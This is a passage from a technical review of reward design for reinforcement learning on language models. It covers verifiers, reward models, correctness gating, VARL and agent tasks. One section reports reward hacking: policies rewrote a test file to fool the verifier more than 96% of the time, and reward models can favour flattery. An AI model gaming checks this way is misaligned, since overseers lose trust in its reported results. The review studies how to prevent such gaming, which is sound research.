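| Half Web with verifier, half Chat with reward model | 77.6% | 81.1% | 43.6% | 72.9% |
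| Half Math with verifier, half Chat with reward model | 81.0% | 81.7% | 46.5% | 76.3% |
| Half Math, half Chat, reward model for both | 78.6% | 81.1% | 54.0% | 76.6% |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Mathematics and code improved by similar amounts in every run. MATH500 has 500 problems, so each score has a standard error of about 1.8 points, and the differences between the trained models are mostly small enough to be due to chance. Training on chat prompts alone, without reference answers, did as well as training on mathematics with a verifier. On the much harder AIME competition problems, the model trained with the verifier scored higher, at 14.3% compared with 11.7%. Reasoning errors on MATH500 fell from 26.6% to about 20%, so the gains didn't come from tidier formatting.

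Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may encode some aspects of correctness. Alternatively, almost any further training may bring out skills the base model already had. When they repeated four of the runs on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had already been instruction-tuned, its MATH500 score went from 43.6% to between 42.6% and 47.8%. None of the runs used a reward model known to ignore correctness, which would have helped separate the two explanations.

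Chat scores depended much more on the reward. With a verifier, AlpacaEval stayed at 35% or below. Switching from the verifier to the reward model added 12.7 points on Web prompts but only 4.4 on Math prompts. The Math gain was probably smaller because two correct solutions to a competition problem differ little in ways a chat user would care about. With the verifier, the model may have improved on chat mostly by learning to give orderly answers, since the Llama model's AlpacaEval score rose only from 20.8% to about 23%, compared with 35.1% after training on chat prompts with the reward model.

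Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, also found that models trained to reason on mathematics did poorly at chat. They kept the long reasoning but replaced the verifier with a reward model trained on human preferences, which scores only the final answer. One Llama model trained this way had an average chat score of 44.0, compared with 35.8 after the same training without reasoning. Long reasoning is therefore also useful for tasks that a verifier cannot check, but here it needed a preference reward.

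Two language models, and no people, judged the chat answers in the study by Yin and colleagues. The second model gave lower scores but the same ranking, and most of the gap remained after correcting for length and formatting. But both sets of scores measured approval, not whether the answers were true, and Wen and colleagues showed that training can raise approval without raising correctness.

The best test of whether the verifier corrects the reward model is the pair of runs on half Math and half Chat prompts, which differ only in how the Math half is rewarded. With the verifier, MATH500 was 2.4 points higher and AIME 1.2 points higher. But when the researchers repeated the run that used only the reward model, it scored 80.6% on MATH500 and 14.4% on AIME, so the verifier's advantage may be chance. The drop on AlpacaEval is less likely to be chance, since the run with the verifier scored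 46.5% and the two without it scored 54.0% and 52.5%. The division by 20 may explain part of this drop, because it also shrinks the differences between chat answers from which the policy learns. In this experiment the verifier acted as a second target that drew some of the training away from chat, with little sign that it corrected the reward model.

Yin and colleagues also applied the rewards one after the other:

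| Order of training | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math with verifier, then Chat | 83.2% | 48.8% | 80.3% |
| Web with verifier, then Chat | 80.0% | 50.1% | 81.6% |
| Chat, then Math with verifier | 80.4% | 52.2% | 80.2% |
| Chat, then Web with verifier | 79.6% | 60.4% | 78.7% |

These models had twice as much training as those in the earlier table, so their high scores don't show that training in separate stages is better than mixing. Preference training needn't damage reasoning, although it did at NAVER. When it followed training with the verifier here, MATH500 rose from 79.8% to 83.2%. When chat training came first, later training on competition problems lowered AlpacaEval by 9 points, while training on the broader Web questions lowered it by less than one. A later stage seems to do more damage when its prompts are narrower.

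### Preferences among right answers

The simplest way to combine two scores for an answer is to add them. In *AutoRule* (2025), a language model checks each answer against a list of rules, and the share of rules that the answer satisfies is added to an ordinary reward model's score. With ten rules, breaking one lowers the total by 0.1. Whether that matters depends on the range of the reward model's scores. The same problem arises when choosing λ for smoothness.

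*Correctness gating* avoids it by counting the second score only for answers that the verifier accepts. *StructReward* (2026) uses

0.10 × format + 0.25 × right + 0.75 × right × steps × (1 + 0.15 × consistency)

where *right* is 1 or 0 and *steps* measures how well the reasoning matches a reference solution. A wrong answer loses everything but the 0.10 for format, however good its steps look.

Adding and gating also differ on problems that the policy can't yet solve. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, adding still ranks them by the reward model's score, which trains the policy to write more pleasing wrong answers. Gating is safer because all eight get zero from the reward model, but the policy then learns nothing from the group.

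A gate ranks answers, but it doesn't give success strict priority when training selects between policies. Suppose all the scores in the *StructReward* formula run from 0 to 1. A policy that is always right but never matches the reference steps averages 0.25, leaving format aside. A policy that is right 40% of the time and matches every step averages about 0.45. If a reward model for style replaced the step-matching score, training could likewise sacrifice correct answers for better-written ones.

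Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, keep the second score small. An answer that passes the gate earns

1 + 0.1 × (its score − the average score of the answers that passed)

and one that fails earns −1. The difference in brackets can't exceed 0.5 in either direction, so the adjustment is at most 0.05 and every answer that passes beats every answer that fails.

In the online experiments, the gate uses a vote instead of a verifier. The model answers the same problem several times, and an answer passes if it matches the most common result. If five answers out of eight give the same wrong result, all five pass and any right answers fail. The scores are computed without human comparisons. One measures the model's confidence in its own words. The other, the entropy score, favours answers whose uncertainty varies a good deal overall but changes smoothly from one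 part to the next.

The limit of 0.05 is also less restrictive than it appears, because this version of GRPO divides each answer's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation. If all eight answers agree, and four have adjustments of +0.01 and four of −0.01, the division turns these into +1 and −1, the same values that right and wrong answers get in an evenly split group. The second score therefore has its full effect where all the answers agree, including where they are all wrong in the same way. This also solves a problem with plain outcome labels, since a policy that always succeeds can still learn which successes are better.

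The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on 30 competition problems without using the answers, then tested it on those problems and three other sets.

| Training of Qwen3-1.7B | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 25.9% |
| Majority agreement only | 25.5% |
| With random scores | 26.0% |
| With confidence | 27.5% |
| With the entropy score | 27.6% |

These gains may be due to chance. The paper reports that the entropy score beat plain agreement by 1.22 points, with a 95% interval from −0.25 to 2.85. On a four-billion-parameter model, the entropy score and plain agreement had the same average, and training with the confidence score did worse than no training.

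The better evidence comes from an offline test with a true gate. Gwak and Ritter kept only answers that matched the known result and trained the model to imitate them, with a weight on each answer of

m × exp(α × score) / (sum of exp(α × score) over the m right answers to that problem)

Weighting right answers by the entropy score gave 29.5%, against 27.6% when they all counted equally (the interval for the gain is 0.44 to 3.44 points). A model can therefore learn something from preferences among right answers that it cannot learn from outcome labels. But these may not be the preferences a reader would express. The entropy score gave better training results than the confidence score, yet a language model that judged the reasoning rated right answers with high confidence scores above randomly chosen right answers, and those with high entropy scores slightly below them.

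### Demonstrations in place of comparisons

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, use the product from the table at the start of the section, but their second score comes from examples of good answers. Their method is VARL, short for Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that an answer came from the demonstrations and not from the policy. The reward is

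(1 if the verifier accepts the answer, otherwise 0) × D

and both networks keep training. The average reward is then the policy's pass rate times the average D of the answers that pass.

For an ideal discriminator,

D = share among demonstrations / (share among demonstrations + share among the policy's answers)

Suppose 90% of human bug fixes are small edits, but only 30% of the policy's working fixes are. A small edit gets D = 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75, while a complete rewrite gets 0.1/(0.1 + 0.7) = 0.125. Once 90% of the policy's working fixes are small edits too, both get 0.5, and D no longer favors small edits because the policy makes them as often as people do in the demonstrations. A reward model trained on comparisons would keep rewarding ever smaller edits, because comparisons show which of two fixes people prefer, not how often people make each kind.

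The bug-fixing test used 22,000 examples of faulty programs with human corrections. VARL raised the share of fixes that passed the tests from 50% to 65%, about the same gain as training on the verifier alone. VARL's edits were about as small as the human ones, while the policy trained only on the verifier learned to rewrite whole programs. Training on the discriminator alone kept the edits small but didn't improve accuracy.

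In a second test, on story writing, the "verifier" was a language model that compared each story with a human one. VARL raised the win rate from 2% to 22%. Training on this judge alone gave slightly more wins, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. VARL kept the mix of tones closer to the human one. The discriminator read summaries of the stories because, with the full text, it relied on length and training became unstable.

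The third test used a verifier that the policy could cheat. The task was to write a program for an arithmetic puzzle and return it along with an unchanged file of tests, but the verifier ran whatever test file the policy returned. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the demonstrations and cheated in a tenth of them by changing the tests. Policies that first imitated the demonstrations and then trained on the verifier cheated more than 96% of the time. Penalties for moving away from the starting model didn't prevent this, even at 100 to 1,000 times the weight in *StructVRM*. With VARL, cheating fell to 1% and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%.

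Here the learned score corrected the verifier. As cheating spread among the policy's answers, it became a sign that an answer came from the policy, and D fell. (By the formula for an ideal discriminator, cheating should have settled at about a tenth, its share of the demonstrations. The lower figure means that the real discriminator differed from the ideal one in a helpful way.)

Multiplying the two scores was essential in this test. Suppose D is 0.5 for honest attempts and 0.02 for cheating ones, and the policy solves 20% of the puzzles honestly. If the scores were added, honest attempts would average 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.70 and cheating ones 1 + 0.02 = 1.02. Honest attempts would score higher only if the policy could solve more than 52% of the puzzles. If the scores are multiplied, honest attempts average 0.10 and cheating ones 0.02, and honest attempts score higher at any success rate above 4%.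 Damani and colleagues found the same pattern when they tried both versions on the puzzles, but the choice made little difference on bug fixing.

The small bonus used by Gwak and Ritter couldn't have done this, because an answer that passes their gate always scores higher than one that fails. Developers should keep the second score small if they trust the verifier, and let it cancel the verifier's approval if they don't. A reward model trained on human comparisons instead of demonstrations could also cancel that approval, but only if its scores had a meaningful zero, which comparisons alone don't supply.

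### Training the reward model on right and wrong answers

Routing and gating do not change the reward model. Gating makes the reward model's mistakes harmless on wrong answers that the verifier rejects, but if the reward model scores flattery highly, the policy will learn to be both right and flattering. On prompts without a verifier, a wrong answer can still earn a high reward by being pleasing.

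Developers can train the reward model itself on pairs of a right and a wrong answer, which correspond to the robot's pairs of a success and a failure. They can mix these pairs with human comparisons in the same preference loss. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, lists several methods that learn from correct and incorrect solutions. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) avoids retraining by giving the reward model eight such pairs along with the answer it has to score. The pairs come from other problems, so the reward model has to apply the general standard that right beats wrong to a problem whose answer it doesn't have.

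This makes the method attractive, because a reward model can score prompts that no verifier covers. For a similar reason, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) rates learned rewards above rule-based ones for generalisation. The same property is also the method's weakness, because a network that can't count the days between two dates may still fit the pairs by learning what right answers tend to look like, much as the reward model for the feeding robot learned the wrong distance.

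*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), from NVIDIA, describes a way to make such shortcuts less useful. Its reward model learned from 82,000 pairs, some with human ratings that included correctness. The developers added pairs in which the worse answer came from the stronger language model and the better one from the weaker. They got some of the bad answers by giving the stronger model a slightly different question. Such an answer is fluent but doesn't address the original question, so a reward model that relies on fluency will rank the pair incorrectly. A developer could build correctness pairs the same way, with polished wrong answers and clumsy right ones. Human comparisons between two right answers would still be necessary, or the reward model would learn to penalize polish.

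Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, train a judge that reasons before it decides. The method has two stages:

1. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a language model to judge answers.
2. The judge compares several answers to each prompt, and its verdicts become the reward for a second model.

They report better results than with either a rule-based verifier or an ordinary reward model, in mathematics and physics as well as on instruction-following tasks without a checkable answer. The judge's ability to reason could explain some of the improvement, but training also seems to have helped, because the trained judge did better than untrained judges that reasoned, including a larger one. This is the best evidence here that verified results can improve judgements where no verifier exists.

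The results the judge learns from limit how good it can be, and simple verifiers fail on complicated answers. The same researchers collected 168 cases in which a rule-based checker and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, disagreed about whether two mathematical expressions were equivalent. According to human labels, o3 was right in 94% of them.

### Long agent tasks

Most of these experiments involve a single answer to a single prompt, and Yin and colleagues leave long agent tasks to future work. An agent may run dozens of searches or edit many files before it produces a result to judge.

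Laboratories mostly rely on verifiers for such tasks. *GLM-5* describes search tasks and more than 10,000 software environments in which programs can check the agent's work. Training compares final rewards within a group of attempts, as GRPO does, without a separate reward for each step. Long attempts also fail for reasons unrelated to the policy, such as a crash of the agent's machine. The developers record the cause of each failure and exclude these attempts, since the policy would otherwise learn from wrong labels. If more than half of the group remains, they fill it with copies of valid attempts. Otherwise, they discard the group.

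*Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Verifier for AI Agents* (2025) adds other scores but gates them so that noisy ones don't lead the agent away from the right result. Its verifier accepts numerical answers with an error of up to 5%.

Human comparisons do appear in work on agents that research a question and write a long report. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) uses them to train a language model that writes a marking scheme for each question:

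1. People compare two reports on the same question.
2. The model writes a list of criteria with weights, and a report's score is the weighted average of its ratings on them.
3. The model earns a reward if its criteria give the higher score to the report people preferred. Smaller parts of the reward cover the format and a language model's opinion of the criteria.
4. The finished criteria then supply the reward for training the research agent.

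A written list of criteria is easier to inspect than a single score because a developer can see whether it includes accuracy. But human comparisons still determine which lists earn a reward. If people preferred a report because they didn't notice a false figure, a list that ignores the figure will be rewarded. The criteria also apply only to the finished report, so a useful early search and a wasted one get the same credit. StepFun's rule on invented references would fit here as a gate, since a program can check whether a source exists even when nobody can verify the whole report.
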